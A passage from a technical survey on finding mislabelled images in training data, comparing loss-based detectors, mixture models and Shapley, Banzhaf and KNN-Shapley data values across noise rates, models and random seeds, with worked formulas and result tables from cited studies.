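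K-means can split the values into two clusters, with the images in the lower cluster listed as suspects. It starts with two centres, assigns each value to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its values and repeats until nothing changes. Kwon and Zou chose it because the number of errors is usually unknown in practice. It suits values that form two separate groups, but when the groups overlap and one is much larger, the boundary falls inside the larger one. Here the boundary is at +0.00066, so the lower cluster contains 332 clean images. Kwon and Zou's stricter rule, which lists only images with values below the lower centre, leaves out most of them. Neither rule can be used to show that a dataset has no errors, since k-means always returns two clusters.

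### Mixture models for training losses

A mixture model gives each image a probability of being mislabelled instead of a yes or no. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, fitted one to the training losses after every epoch:

1. Rescale the losses so that they all lie between 0 and 1.
2. Assume that they come from two distributions, one for clean images and one for mislabelled images, mixed in unknown proportions.
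3. For each image, compute the probability that its loss came from the mislabelled group.
4. Re-estimate both distributions and their proportions, using these probabilities as weights. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to ten times.

If λ is the estimated share of mislabelled images, and p₀ and p₁ are the two distributions, step 3 computes

P(wrong label | loss) = λ · p₁(loss) / [λ · p₁(loss) + (1 − λ) · p₀(loss)]

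The fit gives λ, an estimate of the noise rate. If λ is 0.1 and a given loss is 20 times as common among mislabelled images as among clean ones, an image with that loss has a probability of 2/2.9, or 0.69, of being mislabelled.

Arazo and colleagues used beta distributions because losses on correctly labelled images cluster near zero, where a bell curve fits badly. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, this raised the AUROC by about five points compared with using two bell curves. *DivideMix* (2020) went back to bell curves, on the grounds that they adapt better to how sharply the losses are concentrated.

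Both versions fail once the network has memorised the wrong labels. Early in training, clean images from difficult classes also have high losses, as *Manifold DivideMix* (2023) points out, so both versions favour easy classes.

Another way to set a threshold on a loss-based score is to use a fake class, as Pleiss and colleagues did with AUM. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) also uses a fake class, but sets the cut-off at the average score of its images, whereas Pleiss and colleagues used the 99th percentile. If real errors scored like the fake-class images, with scores spread evenly around the average, this cut-off would miss half of the errors.

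### A fixed inspection budget

A reviewer with time for 50 images can check the 50 most suspect ones. This assumes only that errors are more common near the top of the list than elsewhere.

A reviewer finds more wrong labels with the same number of checks by working in rounds. In *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (2026), a pathologist reviews the electron microscope images whose crowdsourced labels disagree most with the predictions of two models. The models then train again with the pathologist's labels included and select the next batch.

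### Why the sign of a value can mislead

Some values are negative only because of estimation error. Wang and Jia took 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, and computed their values in five runs that differed only in the random seeds used for training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. With that network, the sign of an image's Shapley value depended largely on chance.

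A correctly labelled image can also have a negative value, even when that value is estimated precisely. The image may be of poor quality, or its class may already be too common in the training set, like the photographs of men in Ghorbani and Zou's face data.

A mislabelled image can have a positive value if training on it still improves the model. This is most likely when the class it was given is rare and the image resembles that class.

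### Three radiologists re-read 300 chest X-rays

*Data Valuation for Medical Imaging Using Shapley Value* (2021) has examples of all these cases except estimation error. The X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection whose labels were extracted from radiology reports by text-mining software. The researchers took 2,000 training images, 200 of them labelled "pneumonia", and 500 validation images, about half with that label. They computed embeddings with the CheXNet network, then used truncated Monte Carlo to estimate Shapley values for a logistic regression model.

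Three radiologists, who saw neither the labels nor the values, re-read the 100 lowest-valued, 100 highest-valued and 100 randomly chosen images. Their majority vote counted as the correct label. The number of confirmed labels below follows from the agreement figures in the 2020 preprint:

| Images | Wrong label | Label confirmed | No clear answer | All three readers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
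| 100 lowest-valued | 65 | 19 | 16 | 28 |
| 100 random | 20 | 75 | 5 | 67 |
| 100 highest-valued | 22 | 65 | 13 | 31 |

The bottom of the ranking had more than three times as many wrong labels as a random sample. If about 20% of the 2,000 labels were wrong, the 65 errors found are only about a sixth of the roughly 400 in total.

Flagging every image with a negative value would have worked badly. Of the training images, 830 (41.5%) had negative values, so even if these included all 400 or so errors, more than half of the flagged images would have had correct labels. Eight of the re-read X-rays had part of the lung outside the frame, and six of these had negative values whether or not the label was right.

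The 22 mislabelled images at the high end of the ranking were all X-rays without pneumonia that had been labelled "pneumonia". Each showed some abnormality, such as a mass or a cloudy area in the lung. With only 200 pneumonia labels in the training set, these images still helped the model distinguish diseased lungs from healthy ones. In contrast, 11 of the 13 lowest-valued images with the same labelling error showed normal lungs.

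### Checking, deleting, relabelling or giving less weight

Human review is the safest option, but it is expensive, and the images on the list tend to be hard to label. All three radiologists agreed on only 28 of the lowest-valued X-rays, so a single reader would probably have introduced some new errors. More readers would cost more, and *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) uses one annotator because majority votes use up a limited labelling budget faster.

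Relabelling without a person is riskier. If a program changes the label of every flagged image, each correctly labelled image on the list becomes a new error. Even if the program always picks the right class for the mislabelled images, the total number of errors falls only if precision is above 50%. In the 1,000-image example, changing the lowest 100 labels reduces the number of errors from 100 to 78, while changing every label with a negative value raises it to 159. A program that can keep the original label would add fewer errors. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) assumes that relabelling restores the correct label when it compares detectors, but warns that in practice relabelling can miss errors or add new ones.

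Deleting images can't create wrong labels, but it can discard clean images. In the example, removing the 100 images with the lowest values leaves 39 errors among 900 images, or 4.3%. Removing every image with a value below zero leaves 16 errors among 773, or 2.1%, but discards 143 clean images.

Deleting flagged examples helps when there are many errors and the list is precise. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), deleting them and retraining improved test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. On average, 93.7% of the deleted examples had wrong labels. Deleting the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points. Choosing the examples by loss gave a precision of 75.3% and a final accuracy of 85.8%, compared with 90.2% for the new method. Confident learning reached about the same accuracy as the new method, 90.3%,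 but deleted up to 2.8 times as many examples.

Deleting suspect examples does not always improve a classifier. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) found that no deletion helped, though its dataset contains mobile apps rather than images. The three detectors agreed on only 7,598 of the 870,514 apps, too few to matter much. Deleting a larger group, flagged by one detector, lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.023.

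Giving suspects less weight is a compromise. Arazo and colleagues keep every image but replace its label y in the loss with a blend:

(1 − w) · y + w · z

Here z is the network's own prediction and w is the mixture model's probability that the label is wrong. A clean image keeps its label, while an image whose label is probably wrong is trained mostly towards the prediction. The weight w has to differ between images. With 50% noise on CIFAR-10, a fixed w of 0.2 gave a final accuracy of 56.4%, hardly better than the 55.9% of ordinary training.

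Data values can also serve as weights. Wang and Jia rescaled each value to between 0 and 1 and used it as the probability that an image takes part in a training batch. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, these were the test accuracies:

| Weights | Test accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf values | 0.642 | 0.002 |
| Shapley values | 0.635 | 0.004 |
| Leave-one-out values | 0.618 | 0.005 |
| Uniform | 0.609 | 0.004 |

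Banzhaf weights gave the highest or joint highest accuracy on 11 of the 13 datasets, although the differences on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were smaller than the standard errors. Wang and Jia describe adding wrong labels only for their separate detection test, so much of the gain on CIFAR-10 probably comes from favouring informative images.

Kwon and Zou used max(value, 0) as each image's weight, which excludes every image with a negative value, and trained on a quarter of each dataset. Average accuracy over fifteen datasets was 0.757 for Beta(16, 1), 0.749 for Data Shapley and 0.722 for a random quarter. Leave-one-out weights gave 0.564, so using poor values can give much lower accuracy than choosing images at random.

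### When selecting by Shapley value is guaranteed to work

Deleting the lowest-valued images is the same as selecting the highest-valued ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, proved that this selection is the best possible under a simple condition. For every clean image j, every mislabelled image i and every set S that contains neither, it requires

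U(S ∪ {i}) ≤ U(S ∪ {j})

Replacing a mislabelled image with a clean one never lowers the utility, so if k images are clean, the k images with the highest Shapley values are the best training set of that size.

If replacing a mislabelled image i with a clean image j never lowers the utility U, then no mislabelled image can have a higher Shapley value than a clean one. The value of j minus that of i is a weighted sum of U(S ∪ {j}) − U(S ∪ {i}) over all sets S that contain neither image, and the weights are positive. Banzhaf weights are positive too, so the same argument works for Banzhaf values. The condition also implies that, if there are k clean images, no set of k images has higher utility than the set of all clean ones. Any other set of k images includes a mislabelled image and lacks a clean one, and repeatedly swapping such pairs leads to the clean set without lowering the utility.

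The guarantee applies only when the list is as long as the true number of errors, and real data can violate the condition. For example, replacing one of the 22 useful but mislabelled X-rays with another normal X-ray could well have made the pneumonia model worse.

A stronger guarantee, for every selection size, holds if the utility has the form

U(S) = f(w₀ + sum of wᵢ over the images i in S)

where f is an increasing function and each image has a fixed weight wᵢ. One example is a classifier that predicts by a weighted vote of its training images, tested on a single validation image. Accuracy on many validation images is an average of such functions with different weights, and generally doesn't have this form. Tian and colleagues therefore compute values separately for each validation image and add training images one at a time, favouring those that help where the current selection is weak.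 In two text tasks with injected label noise, ordinary Shapley selection improved as the noise rate rose, but their method still did better.

Without any restriction on the utility, the Shapley values can't show which of two training sets is better. The 2024 paper gives an example with three data sources:

| Sources used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility if all sources differ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
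| Utility if 1 and 2 hold the same data | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every source has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both rows, so a buyer can't tell from the values which row applies. A buyer who can afford two sources can choose any pair in the first row but must include source 3 in the second. In general, n values can't preserve the utilities of 2ⁿ − 1 subsets. Wang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any rule that compares two subsets using only their Shapley values does no better than random guessing. The same is true of leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

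This worst case includes utilities that no real classifier would produce, so the experiments are more relevant to label cleaning. Wang and colleagues used logistic regression and compared Shapley selections with 50,000 random subsets of each size. On datasets without injected noise, the Shapley selection was about as good as the average random subset and clearly worse than the best one. With many flipped labels, it matched or beat the best random subset. The test somewhat favoured Shapley selection, because they used the same validation set to compute the values and to score the selected subsets.

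Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, attribute the failures of selection by value on clean data to diminishing returns. They measure diminishing returns with curvature, which is 0 if every image adds as much to the full dataset as it does on its own, and 1 if some image adds nothing to the full dataset. Near-copies raise curvature towards 1, and selection by value gets worse as curvature rises. Their analysis assumes that no image lowers the utility, so it applies to choosing among clean images, not to removing harmful ones.

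Anyone who has already estimated Shapley values by retraining can check whether selection is likely to work. Wang and colleagues reuse the recorded subset utilities to fit a function of the form f(w₀ + sum of wᵢ) and measure the fitting error. Across 200 versions of each dataset, with 0% to 50% of labels flipped, a smaller error was associated with better selections. When the error was large, the quality of the selections varied widely. The measure is less reliable for comparing datasets from different fields.

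## How detection accuracy changes with the noise rate

A detector with an F1 score of 0.8 at 40% noise can be worse than one with an F1 score of 0.5 at 5% noise. When more labels are wrong, a flagged image is more likely to be mislabelled, so precision rises even if the detector is no better. More noise also makes every model trained on the labels worse. If the validation set comes from the same collection, its labels are wrong about as often, which makes the utility less reliable.

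### More errors, higher precision

The true-positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of correct labels that a detector flags. Precision depends on both rates and on η:

precision = η · TPR / [η · TPR + (1 − η) · FPR]

Suppose a detector flags 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones, whatever the noise rate. In a set of 1,000 images this gives:

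| Noise rate | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 360 of 400 | 60 of 600 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

At 5% noise, two out of three flagged images are false alarms, compared with one in seven at 40%. The AUROC is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on how common the errors are.

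*An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) tested detectors on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. One detector caught more than 99% of the wrong labels at both 5% and 10% noise. Its reported precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 20% of the correct labels at both noise levels. Its precision still rose from 20% to 35%, entirely because there were more wrong labels to find. At 40% noise, precision was 96%. It would have been about 76% if the detector had still flagged 20% of the correct labels, but the detector had also improved and flagged only about 3% of them.

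### What noisier training labels do to a detector

Most detectors get worse as η rises, because their models learn from the noisy labels. F1 can hide this. Pellegrino and colleagues therefore also reported balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of correct labels left unflagged, which doesn't rise just because errors are more common. These are their results for confident learning with the standard cross-entropy loss:

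| Noise rate | CIFAR-10, F1 | CIFAR-10, balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100, F1 | CIFAR-100, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.740 | 0.934 | 0.503 | 0.833 |
| 20% | 0.773 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.815 |
| 30% | 0.771 | 0.862 | 0.680 | 0.785 |
| 40% | 0.769 | 0.802 | 0.712 | 0.746 |

Judging by the two scores together, recall on CIFAR-10 stayed near 93% at every noise rate, while the share of correct labels flagged rose from about 7% to about a third. F1 barely changed because the growing number of mislabelled images offset the false alarms. On CIFAR-100, F1 rose even though the detector got worse.

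A different loss function prevents much of the drop in detection accuracy as noise rises. With Piecewise-zero Loss, which ignores images that fit their labels very badly, balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 0.956 at 10% noise to 0.934 at 40%.

Low F1 scores at low noise rates can also come from errors that were in the data before the experiment. Pellegrino and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 test on test images from which human checkers had removed the known errors. Compared with the main experiment, F1 with cross-entropy rose from 0.503 to 0.576 at 10% noise and from 0.712 to 0.728 at 40% noise. The comparison isn't exact, because the model in the repeat trained on the entire training set instead of four fifths of it.

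A simple calculation shows how the evidence thins out. A model that has learned the label frequencies perfectly gives an image's true class a probability of 1 − η and each wrong class η/(C − 1). The ratio of the two is the margin for error that a loss-based detector has:

| Noise rate | Ratio with 10 classes | Ratio with 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 396 |
| 40% | 13.5 | 149 |
| 60% | 6 | 66 |
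| 80% | 2.3 | 25 |

With ten classes and 80% noise, the correct label is only 2.3 times as likely as any particular wrong one, so a moderate prediction error can make a wrong label seem more likely. With a hundred classes, each wrong label is less likely. But CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the model has less data for estimating how often each label occurs.

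### Loss-based detectors at 20% to 60% noise

How well a loss-based detector copes with heavy noise depends mostly on whether the network has memorised the labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, from November 2026, follows a pretrained vision transformer through 40 epochs of fine-tuning. By the end, the network predicted almost all of the wrong labels it had trained on. The table gives the AUROC on 5,000 training images, averaged over five runs:

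| Detector | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 2 epochs | 0.999 | 0.992 | not reported | not reported |
| Loss after 40 epochs | 0.929 | 0.757 | 0.960 | 0.867 |
| Confident learning | 0.998 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| Label-swap audit, after 40 epochs | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Tripling the noise rate lowered the detection accuracy of the early loss by less than 0.01. With the loss after 40 epochs, accuracy fell by 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100. With confident learning, it fell by 0.014 on CIFAR-10 and 0.027 on CIFAR-100.

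On CIFAR-100, confident learning also became more precise while getting worse as a detector. Its precision rose from 0.76 at 20% noise to 0.90 at 60%, but recall hardly changed and the share of correct labels it flagged rose from about 7% to about 15%.

The label-swap audit is a new detector from the same paper, and it works on a network that has already memorised its labels. If p is the network's probability for the given label, the gradient of the loss (the direction and size of the change that training would make to the weights) has the form

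gradient = −(1 − p) · (gradient of a margin between the given label and the other classes)

When a model memorises a label, p approaches 1 and both the loss and the gradient shrink towards zero. The gradient still shows which weights would change most. The audit takes the gradient's absolute value, divides it by its total size and compares the result with the average pattern of each class. It then gives the image the label of the most similar other class, recomputes the pattern and flags the image if the new label fits better. This needs no cut-off or further training.

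*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) trained a nine-layer network from scratch and used a noisy validation set to choose when to stop, so the network had less time to memorise wrong labels. It flagged exactly as many images as there were errors, so F1 equals the share of errors found.

| Score | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
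| Loss at the last epoch | 9.0% missed | 8.5% | 12.6% | 9.6% |
| Average margin over training (AUM) | 7.1% | 5.6% | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Held-out margin at the last epoch | 10.9% | 9.6% | 18.0% | 12.0% |
| Random guessing | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |

Every score missed a smaller share of the mislabelled images at 50% noise than at 20%, partly because the data contained more errors. For AUM on CIFAR-10, the missed shares imply that the proportion of correct labels wrongly flagged rose from 1.8% at 20% noise to 5.6% at 50%.

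None of these three studies tests random noise above 60%. At 80%, the ratio of 2.3 suggests that detection accuracy would fall much more steeply on CIFAR-10 than it does between 20% and 60%. The fall would probably be gentler on CIFAR-100.

### Estimating the noise rate from a model

Since precision depends so strongly on η, a reviewer needs some idea of the noise rate to know what a list of suspects is worth. A detector that flags a share of the images gives a rough estimate, because

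share flagged = η · recall / precision

The estimate is right when recall and precision are equal, so that the false alarms replace exactly as many errors as the detector misses. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* compares several such estimates on CIFAR-10, for samples in which 20.3% and 58.4% of the labels were wrong:

| Share of images flagged | True rate 20.3% | True rate 58.4% |
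|---|---|---|
| Prediction differs from label, after 2 epochs | 22.0% | 61.0% |
| Prediction differs from label, after 40 epochs | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Most of the 10 nearest images have another label, after 2 epochs | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Confident learning | 20.5% | 54.9% |

Counting disagreements gives a good estimate after two epochs, but after 40 epochs it makes the dataset look nearly clean. The nearest-neighbour vote fails at the higher noise rate for a different reason. When 58% of labels are wrong, a correctly labelled dog shares its label with only about 42% of the dogs around it, so the vote flags it too. A majority vote therefore fails once more than half of the labels are wrong, although the share of agreeing neighbours may still be useful for ranking the images.

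Early estimates can also be too high. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, 8.8% of predictions disagreed with the label after two epochs, partly because the network had not yet learned every class.

### KNN-Shapley with noisy training labels

KNN-Shapley is less exposed to noise than a trained classifier. The embedding comes from a network that never saw the noisy labels, so the distances between images don't depend on η. The recursion computes the value at rank i from that image's own label and the labels further out. If those outer labels stay fixed, changing the label at rank i from a wrong one to a right one raises its value by

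gap(i) = min(K, i) / (K · i)

This is 1/K for the K nearest images and 1/i for an image at any later rank i. With K = 5, it is 0.2 at each of the first five ranks and 0.05 at rank 20. The noise rate does not appear in the formula.

The other training labels still shift an image's value up or down. Let m(i) again be 1 if the label at rank i matches the validation image's label and 0 if it doesn't. Working through the recursion gives

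v(i) = m(i) / max(K, i) − [sum of m(j) / (j(j − 1)) over all ranks j > max(K, i)]

Each KNN-Shapley value includes a sum that depends on which more distant images have matching labels, so random label noise makes it vary. With K = 5 and independent label errors, the sum's standard deviation is at most about 0.026. That is an eighth of the 0.2 gap between matching and non-matching images among the five nearest. Noise in the training labels should therefore obscure this gap only slightly if the validation labels are right and the embedding separates the classes.

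With accuracy-based utilities, by contrast, noise can make a wrong label more likely to change the utility. Suppose a subset classifies an image by a majority vote of 20 nearby labels, in a problem with two classes. One more label changes the result only if the vote is tied. The probability of a tie is about one in a hundred million at 5% noise, 0.2% at 20% and 12% at 40%, so in nearly clean data a wrong label is almost always outvoted. A trained network is not a simple vote, but this may explain part of why adding noise doesn't always weaken the retraining methods.

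### KNN-Shapley with noisy validation labels

Now suppose that the validation labels are wrong at the same rate η, with each error equally likely to go to any of the other C − 1 classes. Take a validation image that really shows a dog, and a dog among the training images. The validation label is "dog" with probability 1 − η and "cat" with probability η/(C − 1). These are also the probabilities that m is 1 for a training dog labelled "dog" and for one labelled "cat". The expected gap between the two is

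[1 − η − η/(C − 1)] · gap(i)

For a validation image that really shows a cat, the gap has the opposite sign and shrinks by the same factor. For any third class, it is zero on average with or without noise. The factor in square brackets therefore applies to the average over all validation images:

| Noise rate in the validation labels | Factor with 10 classes | Clean images worth as much as 100 noisy ones |
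|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.94 | 89 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 60 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 31 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 1 |

The last column squares the factor because averaging over N validation images divides random variation by √N, so a signal half as strong needs about four times as many images. The conversion is rough because it assumes each validation image adds about the same amount of variation with or without label noise.

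The expected ranking does not change at all. If you add up a training image's values over every label that the validation image could have had, the total is always 1/n, because the training label matches exactly one of them. It follows that

expected value = [1 − η − η/(C − 1)] · (value with clean validation labels) + η / [(C − 1) · n]

Noise shifts every image's value by the same constant and scales it by the same factor, so the values move closer together but keep their order. Detection becomes less accurate because there are too few validation images to average out the random errors. At 90% noise with ten classes, the factor is zero, so no number of validation images would help.

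The same factor scales every difference in validation accuracy, so it applies to Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values from retraining. In Kwon and Zou's two-class test with 10% noise in the validation labels, it shrank those differences by a fifth. All of this holds only for random noise. If annotators regularly label trucks as cars in both the training and validation sets, a truck labelled "car" can match the labels of similar validation images and receive a normal value.

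### Noise in the validation images

A validation set can also have correct labels but poor images. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the features of the validation points and left the labels unchanged. They computed KNN-Shapley values with K = 5 on synthetic two-dimensional points and on six real datasets, five tabular and one text. As the noise grew, the values moved towards zero, with a lower average and a smaller spread, and fewer training points had positive values.

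Shen and colleagues trace the shift to changes in which training points are nearest to each validation point, and found two patterns by testing one or two validation points at a time:

- Noise applied to a point near the boundary between classes mostly reduced the spread of the values.
- Noise applied to points well inside a class mostly reduced the number of positive values. With two such points, about 700 fewer training points had positive values, compared with a drop of 300 to 500 when at least one was near the boundary.

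One proposed correction rescales the contributions of the two kinds of points separately, then shifts all the values to restore the original share of positive ones. It brought the values much closer to the originals, but it requires the spread and the share of positive values from the unperturbed validation set, which someone with only blurry validation images doesn't have.

The study used no image data and did not test whether the values still find wrong labels. A uniform shift towards zero would not change the ranking. But some values change sign, so a list of all images with negative values would get longer, and the added images may not be mislabelled.

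### Data values at 5% to 20% noise

The 2023 OpenDataVal benchmark by Jiang and colleagues is the best-known test of data values at several noise rates. It used logistic regression, clean validation labels, and 50 runs of each experiment with different random draws.

With the benchmark's loose k-means cut-off, the F1 of random values rises from 0.09 at 5% noise to 0.17 at 10%, 0.23 at 15% and 0.29 at 20%. A rising curve is therefore no sign of a better detector, and only the distance above chance matters. The eleven methods fell into three groups:

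| Result | Methods |
|---|---|
| Far above chance | Data-OOB |
| Above chance | KNN-Shapley, Data Shapley, Beta Shapley, and DVRL, which learns a weight for each example by reinforcement learning |
| Near chance | Data Banzhaf, leave-one-out, influence function, AME, LAVA, volume-based Shapley |

Average marginal effect (AME) estimates each example's value by regression from models trained on random subsets. LAVA measures how much an example adds to the distance between the training and validation data. The volume-based method does not use labels, so it could not find wrong ones. The Banzhaf values were estimated from 1,000 trained models, far fewer than the 100,000 samples Wang and Jia used to get better results.

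Data-OOB, which checks each label against models that did not train on it, performed best on most datasets and at most noise rates. On MiniBooNE, a tabular dataset of particle-physics measurements, its F1 at 20% noise was 0.65, compared with 0.53 for KNN-Shapley, which came second, and 0.29 for chance. Jiang and colleagues put their one image dataset, CIFAR-10 embeddings, in the appendix with two text datasets. Data-OOB was again clearly the best there, and the Shapley methods were similar to one another and above chance. KNN-Shapley used K = 100, which is a tenth of the training set and about the number of images in each CIFAR-10 class, so an image's 100 nearest neighbours would almost always include images from other classes.

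AME does badly at detection because it makes most values exactly zero. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Valuation by Leveraging Global and Local Statistical Information*, changed it into a Shapley estimator called GLOC. Let U be the list of accuracies, X the table of which examples each subset contained (with fixed scaling) and β the list of values. GLOC chooses the β that minimises

‖U − Xβ‖² + λ₁ · ‖β‖ + λ₂ · sum of S(i, j) · (β(i) − β(j))² over neighbouring examples i and j

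The first term fits the accuracies. The second keeps all the values small without forcing most of them to zero. In the third, S(i, j) is the similarity of examples i and j, with a minus sign if their labels differ. This term gives neighbours similar values if they share a label and pushes their values apart if they don't, which should help to separate a dog labelled "cat" from the dogs around it.

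Zhou and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in five tabular datasets, and used k-means with either two or three clusters, flagging the lowest one. Here are the F1 scores:

| Dataset | Data Shapley, two clusters | GLOC, two clusters | Data Shapley, three clusters | GLOC, three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pol | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| jannis | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| law | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
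| covertype | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| nomao | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

With two clusters, GLOC and Data Shapley perform about equally well. With three, both do worse, and GLOC scores higher on all five datasets only because Data Shapley's performance drops more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the methods other than GLOC give many mislabelled images intermediate values, and that using a third cluster leaves those images off the list of suspected errors.

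The comparison across noise rates, from 5% to 20% on four other datasets, used only the three-cluster rule. GLOC came first at every rate. This doesn't show that GLOC would also lead under the two-cluster rule, which gave both methods their higher scores, because the ordering at 10% noise had depended on the number of clusters.

*KAIROS* (Zhu, Prashant and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on a small clean validation set and measures how far its predicted probabilities for a training image are from the image's given label. A second term compares the image's features with those of the validation and training images. The method uses no training label except the image's own, so the distributions of its scores for clean and for mislabelled images shouldn't depend on η. More noise in the training set would then raise its precision without lowering its AUROC.

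Zhu and colleagues tested only a 20% noise rate, so they did not measure how detection accuracy changes with it. They used 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and 3,700 from STL-10, which also contains photographs in ten classes, with 300 clean validation images each, and two text datasets. Compared with Data-OOB, KNN-Shapley, LAVA and DVRL, KAIROS had the best inspection curve on two of the four datasets and the second best on the other two. Its lead was clearest on STL-10 and a set of news articles. Data-OOB also detected wrong labels well, but it was about 100 times slower than KAIROS on CIFAR-10. KAIROS depends heavily on the 300 validation labels, about 30 per class for the photographs. If those labels were as noisy as the training labels, its classifier would learn from the errors too.

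## How the choice of model changes the ranking

A data value describes an image only in combination with a training set, a model and a utility. Diehl and Wilson write the utility as two steps:

U(S) = V(A(S))

The learning algorithm A turns a subset S of the images into a trained model, and V scores that model on the validation set. A includes the architecture, the embedding, the length of training, the random starting weights and how very small subsets, such as three images, are handled. Two people can therefore both compute the Shapley values of CIFAR-10 correctly and get different rankings because they chose a different A.

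Whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on the model, so a reviewer can search for wrong labels with any model that makes them easy to detect, even if a different model will be used afterwards.

### Frozen embeddings, small networks and deep networks

Many experiments train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, on embeddings from a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. Training is fast, and repeating it on the same data gives practically the same model because the training problem has a single best solution.

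A small network trained from scratch has to learn from raw pixels the features that a pretrained embedding already provides. With a few thousand images it learns much less, and its accuracy also depends on its random starting weights and the order of the training images.

Deep networks such as ResNet-18 usually take too long to train as many times as Shapley and Banzhaf estimates require. At one minute per training, 100,000 trainings take 69 days. A single label also has a tiny effect in a large dataset. At 40% label noise on CIFAR-10, the eight-layer network of Lemire Paquin and colleagues lost 23.8 percentage points of accuracy. That averages roughly 0.001 points for each of about 20,000 wrong labels, while one image in a validation set of 10,000 changes accuracy by 0.01 points.

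Three results for the Shapley value on MNIST, all with 10% of the labels wrong, show how far detection scores can differ between set-ups:

| Model | F1 | F1 by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on embeddings (Kwon and Zou, 2021) | 0.477 | 0.14 |
| Small convolutional network on raw pixels (Wang and Jia, 2022) | 0.135 | 0.10 |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier (the 2023 note that corrected KNN-Shapley) | 0.86 | 0.10 |

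The number of images and the amount of computation also differ, so the model isn't the only cause. But an F1 score for Data Shapley on MNIST means little without a description of the model.

### Five random seeds, five rankings

In 2022, Wang and Jia measured how much the randomness of training changes data values. They took 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, changed 10% of the labels and drew 50,000 subsets for each kind of value. They trained a small convolutional network on every subset five times, with a different random seed each time. This gave five sets of values that differed only because of the seeds.

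The rankings of 20 of these images barely agreed between random seeds for leave-one-out values (rank correlation 0.001) and Shapley values (0.038), but agreed well for Banzhaf values (0.856).

The bottom of the Shapley ranking, where a reviewer would look for mislabelled images, was no more stable than the rest. For any k up to 50, fewer than 10% of the images in the lowest-valued k% stayed there in all five runs. If the rankings were unrelated, about 6% would stay there for k = 50, because an image in the lower half of one ranking would have a one in sixteen chance of being in the lower half of the other four.

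The number of trainings per value probably explains most of the gap. For Shapley values, 50,000 trainings cover 25 random orders of 2,000 images, so each value averages 25 marginal contributions. Each Banzhaf value compares about 25,000 models trained with the image and 25,000 without it.

Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point. This variation adds an error of about √(2/25) = 0.28 points to a Shapley value, but only √(2/25,000) = 0.009 points to a Banzhaf value. If the 2,000 images raise accuracy from 10% to 40%, the average Shapley value is 0.015 points, so the error in a Shapley value is about 19 times the average value.

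The correlation of 0.856 somewhat overstates how well the rankings would agree if someone repeated the whole procedure with new random subsets, because all five runs used the same ones. An image that happened to land in unusually good subsets got too high a Banzhaf estimate in all five runs, and this shared error makes the rankings agree more.

In another test, Wang and Jia varied the noise by averaging the accuracy over several trainings on each subset. They used 500 CIFAR-10 images and a tabular dataset of 200 examples, and compared each ranking with a reference that averaged 50 trainings per subset. Banzhaf rankings stayed closest to their reference, by a margin that grew with the noise. The Shapley estimates again had few samples, because each method had 2,000 subsets, which is enough for only four random orders of 500 images.

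### The safety margin and its limits

Wang and Jia also give a theoretical reason to prefer the Banzhaf value. Take two images i and j, such as a clean one and a mislabelled one. The utility distinguishes them by τ if, at every subset size, adding i instead of j gives a utility at least τ higher on average. The safety margin is the smallest change to the utilities that can reverse the order of such a pair. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in utility over all 2ⁿ subsets.

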